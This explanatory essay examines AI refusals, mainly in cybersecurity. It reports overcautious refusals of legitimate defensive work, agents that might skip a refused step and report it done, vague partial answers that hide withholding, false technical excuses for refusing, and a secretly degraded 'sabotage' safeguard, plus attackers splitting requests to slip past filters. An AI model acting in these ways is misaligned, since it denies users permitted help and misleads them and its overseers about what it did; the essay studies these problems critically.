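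Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals will matter more as companies hand defence over to AI agents. A person who gets a refusal can do the job by hand, but an agent might skip the step and report that it has finished, which would leave the system exposed without anyone knowing.

### How reliable the competition figures are

All three models date from 2024, so the refusal rates themselves are out of date. The method also has weaknesses that affect the comparisons.

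Campbell and colleagues identified refusals with a program that searched the replies for typical phrases. One pattern matched "potentially malicious", which could easily occur in a good answer about malware. Three of the researchers checked 200 replies by hand and counted 35% as refusals, while the program counted 50%. The program and the researchers agreed on 80% of the replies, so the program wrongly labelled 35 replies as refusals and missed 5 real ones.

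If the program made mistakes at the same rates in the full data, about 189 of the 291 replies it labeled as refusals were real refusals, and it missed about 105 more among the other 2,099 replies. The true total would then be about 294, close to the 291 that Campbell and colleagues reported, so the overall rate may be about right even though many individual labels are wrong. The comparisons are less reliable, because the program probably mislabeled answers as refusals most often when they dealt with malware and other alarming subjects, which would exaggerate the effect of attack words.

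The percentages also imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained an attack word, and that these requests led to about 37 of the 291 refusals. Most of the refused requests therefore contained none of the eleven attack words. Only about 130 requests mentioned authorization.

The students chose their own wording, and they may have mentioned the competition mainly when asking for something that sounded dangerous. In that case, the request itself may have caused the refusal, rather than the mention. To test this, Campbell and colleagues used a language model to remove the statements of authorization from refused requests, then resent the requests. The refusal rate for this group of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

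That is better evidence, but it amounts to about 11 fewer refusals. Some refused requests would probably have received an answer on a second try with the same wording, and Campbell and colleagues don't report resending the original requests for comparison. It seems safe to conclude that stating their authorization did not help the students much, but the evidence that it hurt them is weaker.

Some of the refusals were also debatable. One student wanted a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train competitors. Llama 3.3 refused, then answered a slightly reworded version. The student's purpose was legitimate, but a provider that saw only the text might reasonably have hesitated. Campbell and colleagues don't report whether teams that got more refusals did worse in the competition.

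### Evidence from newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the competition study with 2026 models. Most of the newer evidence comes from individual users, apart from Hugging Face's experience and the Vals AI test in which Claude Fable 5 refused nearly all cybersecurity questions.

TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* quotes security specialist Matt Suiche, who complained in June that Fable treated a request to write secure code as security work instead of good programming practice. This mistake discourages programmers from asking for safer code, even if a weaker model then answers the request. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* attributes the strictness to the abilities of Mythos, the model Anthropic built Fable on.

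In another case from June, some people saw ordinary defence where others saw an attack. Willison (2026) relays security expert Kate Moussouris's account that researchers gave Fable 5 code with known or deliberately planted flaws and asked for a security review, which it refused. They then asked it to fix the code, and it did. After reports that someone had jailbroken Fable's protections against hacking, the American government used export controls to block the model. Moussouris objected that the researchers' requests were defensive and argued, in a passage Willison quotes, that the ability to answer them "cannot be removed without making the model worse at fixing bugs".

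These cases show that the problem persisted after the 2024 models, but not how common it is, because people whose requests were answered had no reason to complain.

### Why defence looks like attack

To repair a security flaw, a programmer has to find it and understand what an intruder could do with it, and an intruder needs the same information. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to check a private codebase for common security flaws. The request could come from the company that owns the code or from a thief who has just copied it, and nothing in it shows who owns the code or what the sender will do afterwards.

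Refusals in the competition seem to have depended more on a request's whole meaning than on keywords, at least in the older models. A better list of keywords might therefore not be enough, though it might help if Suiche was right that Fable's filter reacted to keywords. Campbell and colleagues trained simple programs to predict which requests the models had refused. They scored each program by how often it ranked a refused request above an answered one, so guessing would score 0.5. A program that used only the presence of attack words or a statement of authorization scored 0.572, while one that used a numerical summary of the request's whole meaning scored 0.827.

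The models therefore seem to have reacted to subject matter close to hacking, regardless of the student's wording. Models similarly over-refuse harmless questions about killing a Python process, but a better model can recognise that those questions aren't about violence. The student's problem is harder to fix because a defender who asks how malware survives a restart really is asking about malware.

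### Why most alarms are false

Attackers are also rare among the people who use a chatbot. Suppose that a provider receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are malicious, and that its filter catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the other 999,000. It then raises 950 correct alarms and 19,980 false ones, so the share that are correct is

950 / (950 + 19,980) ≈ 4.5%.

Only about one flagged request in 22 is malicious, so a flag is a poor reason to close someone's account. But a flagged request is about 45 times as likely to be malicious as one picked at random, so it is worth a closer look.

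A filter that caught every malicious request would raise the share of correct alarms only to 4.8%. If the filter instead caught 95% of malicious requests but wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless ones, the share would rise to about 49%. A provider that wants more of its alarms to be correct should therefore work mainly on reducing false alarms.

The 2% is also an average over all harmless requests, including recipes and birthday poems. Suppose that 10,000 of the million requests come from security defenders and that the filter flags 30% of those, roughly the rate for competition requests with an attack word. Defenders would then send 1% of the requests but receive 15% of the false alarms (3,000 of 19,980). The provider could report a 2% false alarm rate while blocking 30% of its security customers' harmless requests.

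### How retries make an honest user look suspicious

A defender with an urgent problem will probably try again after a refusal. They may remove the words that might have caused it, explain that the work is authorised, or split the job into smaller questions. Attackers also reword harmful requests to disguise them, often falsely claim to be authorised, and split up their requests so that no single one gives them away.

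Each retry can bring another refusal, and then another attempt. A monitoring system that reviews the conversation will find several blocked requests about malware, reworded each time and accompanied by claims that nobody can check. The record looks much worse than it did after the first message, even though the person's purpose hasn't changed. Some of the people in Kireyev's study who turned to jailbreak tactics after a refusal may have had good reasons for their original request.

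This matters most when a provider counts blocked requests and acts against accounts that have too many. Suppose a provider sends a warning after three blocked requests in a month. A defender asks ten security questions that month, and the filter has a 12% chance of blocking each one, about the rate in the competition. If the defender drops every question the filter blocks, the chance of a warning is about 11%.

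Now suppose the defender tries twice more after every refusal, and the filter blocks half of these retries because they resemble a request it has already blocked. The chance of a warning rises from about 11% to about 42%. Out of 1,000 such defenders, about 310 more would get a warning only because they retried.

The provider could count blocked tasks instead of blocked messages, so that three attempts at one question count once. In this example, that would bring the figure back to 11%. The provider would need to limit how many attempts count as one task, since otherwise an attacker could keep rewording the same harmful request and get only one mark against the account. The provider could also have a person review the account before sending a warning, or ask the user for evidence of their job.

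Delangue named "getting your account flagged" as one of the dangers of using commercial models during an attack, but he did not say this had happened to Hugging Face. Nobody seems to have counted how many defenders have received warnings or lost accounts for their work. A company that relies on one provider may lose its coding assistant and customer service chatbot along with its security tool if its account is closed. A defender who has had one warning may also stop asking about malware.

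A ban may be a smaller problem for a skilled attacker. Cisco Talos reports that after providers banned state-sponsored hackers, the hackers moved their work to models they ran themselves. Bans probably work better against less capable attackers, who can't easily set up a good model of their own.

### Why providers give little weight to a stated purpose

Campbell and colleagues want models to take authorization into account, and point out that in real security work authorization is explicit and can be checked. A company can show a signed contract that permits a tester to attack its network. A claim of permission typed into a chatbot doesn't prove authorization, because anyone can type one.

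If a provider told its model to trust people who say they are defenders, attackers would learn of this within days and make the same claim. The claim would then no longer separate the two groups, and the provider would have lost its protection. Treating such claims with some suspicion can even be reasonable. In the competition, about 6% of requests mentioned authorization. If the same share of the 999,000 harmless requests above did so, that would be about 60,000 requests. If half of the 1,000 malicious requests also claimed authorization, about one claim in 120 would be false. A request with such a claim would then be about eight times as likely to be malicious as the average request, even though more than 99% of these claims would be true.

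The figure of one half is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If attackers and defenders made the claim equally often, it would carry no information, and a model that refused more because of it would be punishing people for explaining themselves. Even if refusing more after the claim is statistically sound, it is bad design for psychological acceptability. Most people expect an explanation to help, so a user who is refused again after giving an honest one will probably conclude that the system makes no sense.

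Identity checks for defenders are based on the idea that a claim is more credible when it is hard to fake. But a company in Hugging Face's position may not discover that it needs approval until a break-in is under way, when it has no time to apply.

### Judging a request by its content

Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI security company Irregular, propose that models should ignore a request's stated purpose and judge what the answer would do. They tested three leading models with a request to search a company's cloud storage for files of passwords, copy them and delete the records of the search. All three refused when the request had one introduction and complied when it had another, although the requested actions were identical.

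Linder and colleagues' framework rates each request on five properties. They chose these by having experts label examples and then looking for pairs of examples that the ratings failed to separate. The table applies the framework to Hugging Face's request for help with its log. The ratings in the table are guesses, except the one for defensive benefit, which is based on the "significant" rating Linder and colleagues give a similar request, to look for intrusions in a record of network traffic.

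| Property | What it measures | Likely rating for Hugging Face's log |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would carry out | Minimal |
| Offensive risk | How much harm that attack could do | Low |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer supplies | High |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve protection | Significant |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest people ask for this | Occasional |

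A provider can set its own rules based on the ratings. The strictest rules that Linder and colleagues illustrate allow a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. Hugging Face's request would probably pass even these. The request to copy the password files would fail with either introduction, because its risk is medium and it does little for defence. Content-based rules can therefore be stricter than current models towards somebody with a convincing story, and more lenient towards a defender with an alarming log file.

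The framework counts defensive benefit across everyone who might send a request, but considers the harm that a single answer could do, because a few attacks cause most of the damage. A simplified version of the comparison is

value of answering = honest requests × benefit of each − malicious requests × increase in the chance of a successful attack × harm of the attack.

Suppose 999 defenders and one attacker ask the same question, and an answer saves each defender two hours, 1,998 hours in total. If the answer makes the attacker 1 percentage point more likely to succeed, and the victims of a successful attack would lose 50,000 hours, the expected harm is 500 hours, so the model should answer. If the attack would shut down a hospital network and the victims would lose a million hours, the expected harm is 10,000 hours, so the model should refuse, even though 999 of the 1,000 people asking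 are honest. Hospital defenders would then need another way to get an answer.

In practice, nobody knows these quantities precisely. Linder and colleagues had experts rate requests by hand. The experts sometimes disagreed, for instance about how much skill a task required, and their estimates of how often honest people make a given request depended on where they had worked. A provider would have to train a classifier to rate millions of requests, and that classifier would also produce false positives.

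Linder and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework assesses requests one at a time. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, the attackers split their work into pieces that each seemed harmless, and rules of this kind might have allowed every piece. A provider can check a user's whole history for signs of split-up work, but a defender who splits up a job after a refusal may leave the same signs.

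## How a refusal is explained and whether users accept it

People sometimes accept a decision that goes against them because they think the rule is reasonable and whoever applied it was fair. The perceived legitimacy of an AI safeguard is users' belief that the rule and the company enforcing it deserve to be obeyed. This belief could matter a good deal, because a provider can rarely punish someone for rewording a question, and the user may have another chatbot to try.

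### Why people obey laws they could break

The best-known evidence on legitimacy comes from Chicago, where interviewers working for the psychologist Tom Tyler telephoned a random sample of 1,575 residents in spring 1984 and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. Tyler compared three reasons for obeying the law in everyday life: the risk of punishment, the legitimacy of the authorities, and the person's own view of right and wrong. *Obeying the Law in America*, Tyler's summary of the research, reports that legitimacy and morality both influenced compliance. In *Why people obey the law*, Tyler (2006) concluded that people obey mainly because they respect legitimate authority, not because they fear punishment.

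That respect seemed to depend more on fair procedure than on winning. Someone who got a fine could still respect the court if it had listened to them. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, divide legitimacy into feeling obliged to obey the authorities and trusting them. They warn that threats can weaken people's own commitment to a rule.

Researchers still dispute whether fair treatment causes obedience. A person brought up to respect the police may describe a traffic stop as fair and also keep to the speed limit, even if the officer's manner had no effect. Interviewing the same people twice helps, because it shows whether their opinions changed after a bad experience. But nobody assigned the good and bad experiences at random, and Tyler's analysis of such experiences included only 291 people from the second round of interviews. The interviews also relied on people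 to admit their own offences.

If the link is causal, the earlier sketch of who bypasses a safeguard needs another term. A user takes the safe route when

burden of the safe route ≤ burden of the bypass + expected loss + reluctance to break the rule.

For the employee who had to remove customers' names from letters, the safe route took 10 minutes and the bypass amounted to 5. If the employee respected the rule, and breaking it bothered them as much as 6 minutes of extra work, the bypass would amount to 11 minutes and they would remove the names. The company would not have to make the work quicker or watch anyone more closely.

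Tyler's work is a reasonable source of ideas about refusals, but it can't show that those ideas would work on a chatbot's users, because an AI company differs from a court. Its users didn't elect anyone to write the rules, and they can leave much more easily than a Chicago resident can escape the law.

### What fair procedure would mean for a refusal

Four elements of fair procedure are voice, neutrality, respect and explanation. Voice means that people can give their side and that doing so might change the result. A chatbot seems well suited to this, since the user can reply. But the students in the cyber defence competition said they were authorised, and it didn't help them much. An appeal was followed by help in a case described by a commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic's filter had treated the commenter's question about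 debugging as a cybersecurity violation and passed it to a weaker model. The commenter opened a new chat and told Fable what had happened, and Fable apologised and helped. This may have worked because the wording was new, not because of the appeal.

Neutrality requires that the same rule apply to everyone and that whoever applies it have no stake in the outcome. A model that answers a request in one wording but refuses it in another doesn't meet the first requirement. A company that restricts what its competitors may ask has trouble meeting the second.

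A respectful refusal doesn't treat the user as a suspect. The same commenter was surprised to find the rejection "very jarring" and somewhat offensive. Assuming the user means no harm is also usually accurate, since false alarms tend to outnumber correct ones.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) distinguishes refusals that give no reason from those that cite a lack of ability and those that cite the provider's policy. Knowing the reason helps users decide what to do next. They can upload a file that the model couldn't access, but uploading it won't help if a policy forbids the answer.

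The stated reason for a refusal may also be wrong. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) asked models to repeat Wikipedia passages on social issues, and GPT-4.1 often refused on the grounds that the text was too long. The paper considers some of the models' reasons dubious and treats them as learned phrases that may not describe the real cause. In the LMArena votes, technical refusals won twice as often as ethical ones, so a company that trained its model only to please voters might teach it to claim falsely that it can't do a task.

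The reason given for a refusal is more reliable if it comes from the classifier that blocked the request. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, software that connects directly to the model receives a reason and a category when a classifier blocks a request. An honest user can tell roughly what went wrong from a category such as "biology". Naming the exact phrase that triggered the block would help that user more, but it would also help someone disguise a harmful request.

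### The experiment with 480 people

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested how people react to different kinds of refusal. They recruited 480 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person used four simulated chatbots, which covered offensive language, dangerous or sensitive topics, false information and privacy. With each chatbot they saw two questions, one with a harmless motive and one with a malicious one, and rated the replies on seven-point scales, giving 3,840 judgements in all.

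The questions were neutral, and only the motive changed. One asked for classic jokes that had stood the test of time. In the harmless version, the participant was a humorist collecting jokes for a coffee-table book. In the malicious version, the participant wanted jokes that could be turned against particular people. GPT-4o had written the replies in advance, in five styles:

| Style | What the reply does | Reaction compared with a full answer |
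|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines without giving a reason | Worst |
| Redirection | Declines and offers related information | Better than a direct refusal |
| Explained refusal | Declines and gives a reason | Slightly better than redirection, especially on transparency |
| Partial answer | Gives general information without saying that it leaves anything out | Less than half the harm of a direct refusal |
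| Full answer | Answers completely | – |

Every participant got one full answer and one refusal from each chatbot, so about 480 judgements concern each of the four weaker styles.

"Less than half" refers to the drop in satisfaction compared with a full answer. Suppose satisfaction averaged 6 out of 7 after a full answer and 3 after a direct refusal, a drop of 3 points. A partial answer would then lower satisfaction by less than 1.5 points, to above 4.5. People still liked partial answers less than full ones.

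The motive participants were assigned had almost no effect on their ratings overall. They preferred a full answer even when playing someone who meant harm. Those assigned a malicious motive reacted worse to a correct refusal than those assigned a harmless motive did to a mistaken one. A provider that maximised satisfaction would therefore answer everyone. Providers can use satisfaction ratings to choose between two ways of refusing a request, but not to decide which requests to refuse.

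Motive may have had a weak effect because some participants ignored their assigned roles. Zheng and colleagues could not confirm that people stayed in role, and a participant who didn't would rate the reply to a request for jokes the same way under either motive. Participants also had no need for the answers, whereas a person with a real problem might like a general reply at first and become annoyed later when they tried to use it.

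How well a reply matched participants' expectations explained more of the differences in their ratings than anything else the researchers measured. But participants rated the match themselves just after reading the reply, so those who liked it may have been inclined to say they had expected it. The result therefore doesn't show that warning users to expect refusals would make refusals more welcome.

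Zheng and colleagues adapted three of their refusal styles, and took some of their measures, from an earlier experiment by Wester, Schrills and colleagues, *"As an AI language model, I cannot"* (2024), which did not assign motives to participants. Wester and colleagues also found that refusals without a reason were particularly frustrating, so two experiments provide evidence against the bare "I can't help with that." The experiments are not fully independent, since they share styles and measures, but adding a short reason takes the provider very little effort.

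### Partial answers that hide what they leave out

The partial answers in the experiment were misleading by design. Zheng and colleagues define a partial answer as one that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete". It contains no statement of refusal, and the researchers say it creates an illusion of compliance. They compare it to the tact people use to avoid straining a relationship.

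A chatbot's user often has a decision to make, so she needs to know when it won't help, even if a vague reply would seem more tactful. Suppose a woman asks how to find out who runs an anonymous account that has been posting about her. The chatbot might reply that online identity is complex, that people leave many traces, and that privacy matters to everyone. She may ask three more questions before she suspects that it will never tell her. It could instead state its limit openly: "I won't help identify the person behind the account. I can help you save the posts as evidence and report them." This withholds the same information, but she knows at once that she must look elsewhere for it, and she can save and report the posts in the meantime.

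Users who don't realize that a chatbot has refused can't decide whether to reword the request or go elsewhere. A provider worried about circumvention might prefer refusals that go unnoticed, because users don't try to get around a refusal they haven't noticed. For the same reason, a low number of repeated attempts doesn't prove that users accept a rule.

Participants rated partial answers above direct refusals on every positive measure, including transparency. They did so even though the partial answers were deliberately vague and "I can't answer that" makes clear what the chatbot is doing. Asking users whether a refusal was honest is a poor check if the refusal works by keeping them from noticing it.

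Zheng and colleagues found that the nine models they tested seldom gave partial answers. Most of the reward models they tested (programs that score a model's answers during training) also rated such answers poorly. The researchers present this as a gap between training and what users want. Some of that gap may be worth keeping, at least until someone repeats the experiment with partial answers that are clearly labeled as partial. Users might like those answers less, but how much less is unknown.

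Newer models may be moving towards vague refusals. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* describes replies that imply some compliance but don't do what the user asked, and finds them increasingly common in models such as GPT-5. For example, a model may paraphrase a passage that the user wanted word for word. OpenAI's safe-completion training rewards a model for clearly explaining a refusal, so it doesn't require this evasion. But rewarding helpful-sounding alternatives could encourage it if graders don't notice what the reply leaves out.

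### ChatGPT's switch to a different model

A provider can also send a flagged request to another model. The user gets an answer, which is usually better than none, but not from the model they chose.

In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those where the user showed signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, and OpenAI's tests had found that they followed its safety guidelines more consistently.

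By the end of the month, many paying customers were angry that they couldn't turn the switching off and often couldn't tell when it happened (Nield, *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*). One complained of "silent overrides" and said the menu for choosing a model was theatre. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained that the system switched models one message at a time and only temporarily, and that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked". Since the model could change with every message, a user who wanted to be sure which model had replied would have had to ask after every reply.

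Some of the complaints were about procedure. *Complaints about secretly switching models*, a post on OpenAI's forum, objects that the screen still showed the name GPT-4o, though its writer was willing to accept GPT-5. A label beside each reply would have met that complaint. *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?* asks for a way to opt out, which a label would not provide.

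OpenAI had already lost some goodwill in August, when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. It brought the model back after protests. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of those protests, found that being forced to switch made people angrier, especially customers who had built their work around the model.

A much larger study covers the whole dispute. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o, written between August 2025 and March 2026, and had a language model sort them. Of the 27,560 posts that made a demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, and 42% wanted access to GPT-4o. About 21% opposed routing and similar changes to the model's behaviour, while 20% wanted more control for users. (A post could make several demands.)

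These figures seem to favour better explanations, but many people who opposed routing and similar changes still wouldn't have wanted the answer they got, even with a courteous notice. In 39% of the posts opposing these changes, people said that the alternatives were not good enough, and in 30% they mentioned the style or quality of the replies. Only 15% of the posts appealed to users' rights or the legitimacy of the decision.

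The posts come from 6,270 accounts, averaging nearly ten posts each, so they represent committed campaigners better than ordinary customers. Wu's checks on the sorting are also unfinished and so far cover only the reasons, not the demands.

Turley explained how the routing worked but offered no way to turn it off. One argument for withholding that option is that a person in crisis might be the first to turn off a protection meant for them. Telling users about the change of model is easier to defend than letting them prevent it, although the notice would need careful wording. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) argues that in conversations about mental health, the experience of a refusal continues past a single reply. Someone who has just confided in a chatbot could take an abrupt change of model as a rejection.

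### Claude Fable 5 and the hidden safeguard

Anthropic was more open about most of its rerouting. When it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it used an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer requests that its classifiers linked to hacking, biology, chemistry or attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities. Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened, said it affected fewer than 5% of sessions, and admitted that the classifiers would catch some harmless requests.

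The notice was easier to see in some places than others. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log but did not mention it in the answer, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

Anthropic treated frontier AI development differently. If someone asked for help with building the systems used to train a large model, for example, Fable 5 would still answer, but the company would secretly make the answer less effective. Anthropic left this out of the launch announcement, but the 319-page system card described the safeguard as "not visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

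The reaction was out of proportion to that number. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports criticism from open-source developers, former Anthropic employees and safety researchers who usually side with the company. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage".

A small calculation shows how a rare hidden safeguard can worry so many people. Suppose that it weakens 2% of an AI researcher's requests, that 80% of the weakened answers are noticeably poor, and that 10% of ordinary answers are poor anyway. The share of poor answers caused by the safeguard is

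(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 14%.

About six in seven of the poor answers are ordinary mistakes, but the researcher can't tell which, so all of them become suspect. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that its author's friends in safety research couldn't work out whether the safeguard covered their work and were very hesitant to use Fable at all.

By 11 June, Anthropic had reversed the policy. It apologised and announced that requests about frontier AI development would visibly go to Opus 4.8, like those about biology. In an explanation reproduced by Willison, the company said that visible safeguards take longer to build because they "can be probed" by anyone who sees a block, changes the request and tries again. Hidden safeguards, it said, can be narrower and make fewer mistakes. It warned that users might now see more false positives.

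This openness had a drawback for some harmless users. One LessWrong commenter had Fable check the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper and found that Opus 4.8 had taken over. The answer was good enough that the commenter wouldn't have noticed the switch without being told. But people can complain about a false positive only if they see it. The essay's author credited such complaints with much of the earlier improvement in Anthropic's classifiers, and feared that a hidden filter could stay inaccurate or grow broader without anyone outside the company knowing.

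Making the safeguard visible did not settle whether the rule was fair. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi accepted that Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the restriction and considered only the secrecy a serious mistake. Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this category of refusal. In Goldman's report, Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier AI research while hindering everyone else. Anthropic said the restriction was meant to avoid speeding up developers who might have weaker safeguards. That may be sincere, but the company also benefits when its rivals work more slowly, and a clearer notice doesn't remove that conflict of interest.

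Anthropic changed what its biology filter blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked so that people in other fields could have it weeks or months sooner. The company then rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained the classifier. After the August update, a patient could ask Fable 5 to interpret a blood test without the question going to another model, which helped the patient more than any explanation of why the model couldn't answer. In September, Fable 5.1 kept that improvement, and some users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

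### Feelings measured, behaviour unknown

Zheng and colleagues asked participants how frustrated they were and whether they would use the chatbot again. They didn't give anyone a chance to reword the question or open another chatbot, and people often don't do what they say they will. Wu counted demands on social media, which would miss customers who left without posting about it. Only 2.3% of the posts were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o, but that is weak evidence of how many people switched.

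The closest thing to evidence about behaviour is an anecdote from Joseph Perla, who founded a company that directs requests to different AI models. He told Axios that customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. Anthropic was already telling users about most of these interventions, so notice alone evidently didn't satisfy those customers. Nobody has shown that explaining a refusal well makes people less likely to attempt a jailbreak, and it may have little effect on people who do it for fun.

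A provider could test whether the way a refusal is explained affects whether users accept it by randomly varying the reply when its model refuses a real request. One group would get a bare refusal, another a truthful reason, and a third a limited answer that is labeled as limited. Researchers would count how many people tried again, including in new conversations, and independent reviewers would separate the harmless requests from the harmful ones. In the chatbot logs that Kireyev studied, at most about 11% of refusals led to another attempt in the same conversation. The experiment would need about 3,500 refusals in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 11% to 9%, and a large provider could probably collect that many in a day.

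If the researchers added a fourth group that got vague answers, those users might well make the fewest repeated attempts. The researchers would have to ask them whether they had realised that the chatbot was withholding information.

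## Obstacles that prevent harm: limits on paracetamol packs

In September 1998, the United Kingdom limited how much paracetamol a shop could sell in one pack. Paracetamol, which Americans call acetaminophen, is a common painkiller that can fatally damage the liver in an overdose. Anyone could get round the limit by going to a second shop, just as a chatbot user can easily reword a refused question. Deaths still fell, and the pack limit is some of the best evidence that a deliberate obstacle can prevent harm even when it is easy to evade.

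### Deaths before and after the limit

The law reduced the maximum pack size in supermarkets and other ordinary shops from 24 tablets to 16. Pharmacies, which previously had no limit, were restricted to packs of up to 32. The same limits applied to aspirin, so that people would not switch to it. The main aim was to reduce the amounts people kept at home.

The psychiatrist Keith Hawton has led most of the research on the law. *UK legislation on analgesic packs* (Hawton, Simkin and colleagues, 2004) compared the years before and after the law. Suicides involving paracetamol or aspirin fell by 22% in the first year and stayed lower for the next two. At six liver units in England and Scotland, average yearly admissions for paracetamol poisoning fell from 349 to 230, and transplants from 32 to 21.5.

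A comparison like this can mistake an existing trend for the effect of a law. Hawton, Bergen and colleagues (2013), in *Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths*, therefore used an interrupted time series, which estimates what would have happened if the old trend had continued. They had 23 quarters of data on deaths in England and Wales from before the law and 45 from after it, covering 1993 to 2009. In simplified form, they fitted the line

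deaths per quarter = a + b × time + c × law + d × time since the law,

where "law" is 0 before October 1998 and 1 afterwards. The terms with a and b describe the old trend, c is any sudden step when the law began, and d is any change in the slope. The estimated effect is the gap between the new line and the old trend, measured halfway through the later period.

| Outcome | Change per quarter (95% confidence interval) | Total over 11¼ years |
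|---|---|---|
| Paracetamol deaths by suicide or of undetermined intent | −17 (−25 to −9) | 765 fewer |
| The same, plus accidental deaths | −22 (−30 to −14) | 990 fewer |
| Registrations for a liver transplant | −11 (−20 to −1) | 482 fewer |
| Liver transplants | −3 (−12 to 6) | no clear change |

The 765 fewer deaths amount to a 43% fall. When the researchers assumed more cautiously that deaths would not have risen without the law, the fall was 35%, and the drop in registrations was no longer statistically significant. The evidence on transplants is even weaker. The 2004 study found about a third fewer transplants, but the later one couldn't rule out an increase.

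### Whether the law caused the fall

Deaths from other kinds of poisoning were falling too. Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007), in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, compared yearly death rates in England and Wales from 1993 to 2004. The paracetamol rate fell from 8.8 per million people in 1997 to 5.3 in 2004, but the rates for aspirin and antidepressants fell in a similar way. Morgan and colleagues found little evidence that the law had reduced paracetamol deaths beyond this wider decline.

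Buckley and Gunnell (2007), in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, replied that these drugs were poor comparisons. The limits covered aspirin too, so a matching fall in aspirin deaths could be evidence for the law. Doctors were also prescribing newer antidepressants that are less toxic in overdose, which would have reduced antidepressant deaths regardless of the limits.

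In the 2013 study, Hawton and colleagues adjusted for deaths from other drugs, and their estimate for paracetamol barely changed. Those other deaths fell by 25%, but without a sudden drop in October 1998. The sudden drop in paracetamol deaths, however, depends on the starting date used. Smaller packs began to appear about nine months before the law took effect, and when the researchers moved the starting point to January 1998, paracetamol deaths still fell significantly but no longer showed a sudden drop.

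A rough calculation gives a lower estimate of the deaths prevented. If a reduction of 17 deaths a quarter is 43% of the expected number, about 39.5 people would have died each quarter without the law, and about 22.5 did. If paracetamol deaths would have fallen by 25% anyway, as deaths from other drugs did, the expected number drops to about 29.6. The law would then have prevented about 7 deaths a quarter, or some 320 in all.

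Scotland had the same law, and two Scottish studies cited by Buckley and Gunnell found no change. Scotland has about a tenth as many people as England and Wales, so a moderate fall would be harder to detect there. The law probably saved lives, perhaps hundreds, but the figure of 765 depends on an estimate of how many people would have died without it, which nobody could observe.

### Why a second shop was enough of an obstacle

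The law did not lead to a lasting drop in the number of people who came to hospital after a paracetamol overdose. But the overdoses became smaller, and large ones were 20% less common in the second and third years. This suggests that many people still acted on impulse but had less paracetamol in the house when they did.

Brand, Bale and colleagues (2024) report in *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England* that 77% of 127 patients at one hospital had used tablets that were already at home. Earlier interviews found that most such patients had thought about the act only very briefly beforehand. To get more tablets, a person in that state would have to go out and perhaps visit two shops, and by then the impulse may have passed.

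Suppose that every 10 minutes, half of the people who still have a harmful impulse lose it. After a 20-minute delay, 0.5² = 25% of the original group still intend to act. If they had a plan instead, and half of those remaining gave it up every two weeks, more than 99.9% would still intend to act after the same delay. The rates are invented, but they illustrate why a short delay can prevent many impulsive acts and hardly any planned ones.

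Sales figures complicate this explanation, because total sales rose from 520 million tablets in 1996–7 to 580 million in 2001–2. The average pack of paracetamol shrank from 35 tablets to 24, but shoppers bought more packs. Nobody seems to have measured how much paracetamol households had at any one time, so the smaller supply at home is an inference.

The limit does less to stop people who plan. In Brand and colleagues' study, the 17% who had bought tablets in order to overdose had higher suicidal intent on average and took larger overdoses. Buckley and Gunnell cite a London study in which 46% of overdose patients had bought potentially toxic amounts in ways that broke the spirit of the rules. So people often got around the limit even while deaths were falling.

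Even smaller packs may not help if shops ignore the rules. Ireland introduced lower limits in 2001, but *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol in the United Kingdom* (Hawton, Bergen and colleagues, 2011) found that overdoses there were about the same size as in England, because people used about 27% more packs. Researchers in Dublin had bought more than the legal amount in a single purchase at half of the pharmacies and most other shops.

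### Pseudoephedrine and the producers who found another source

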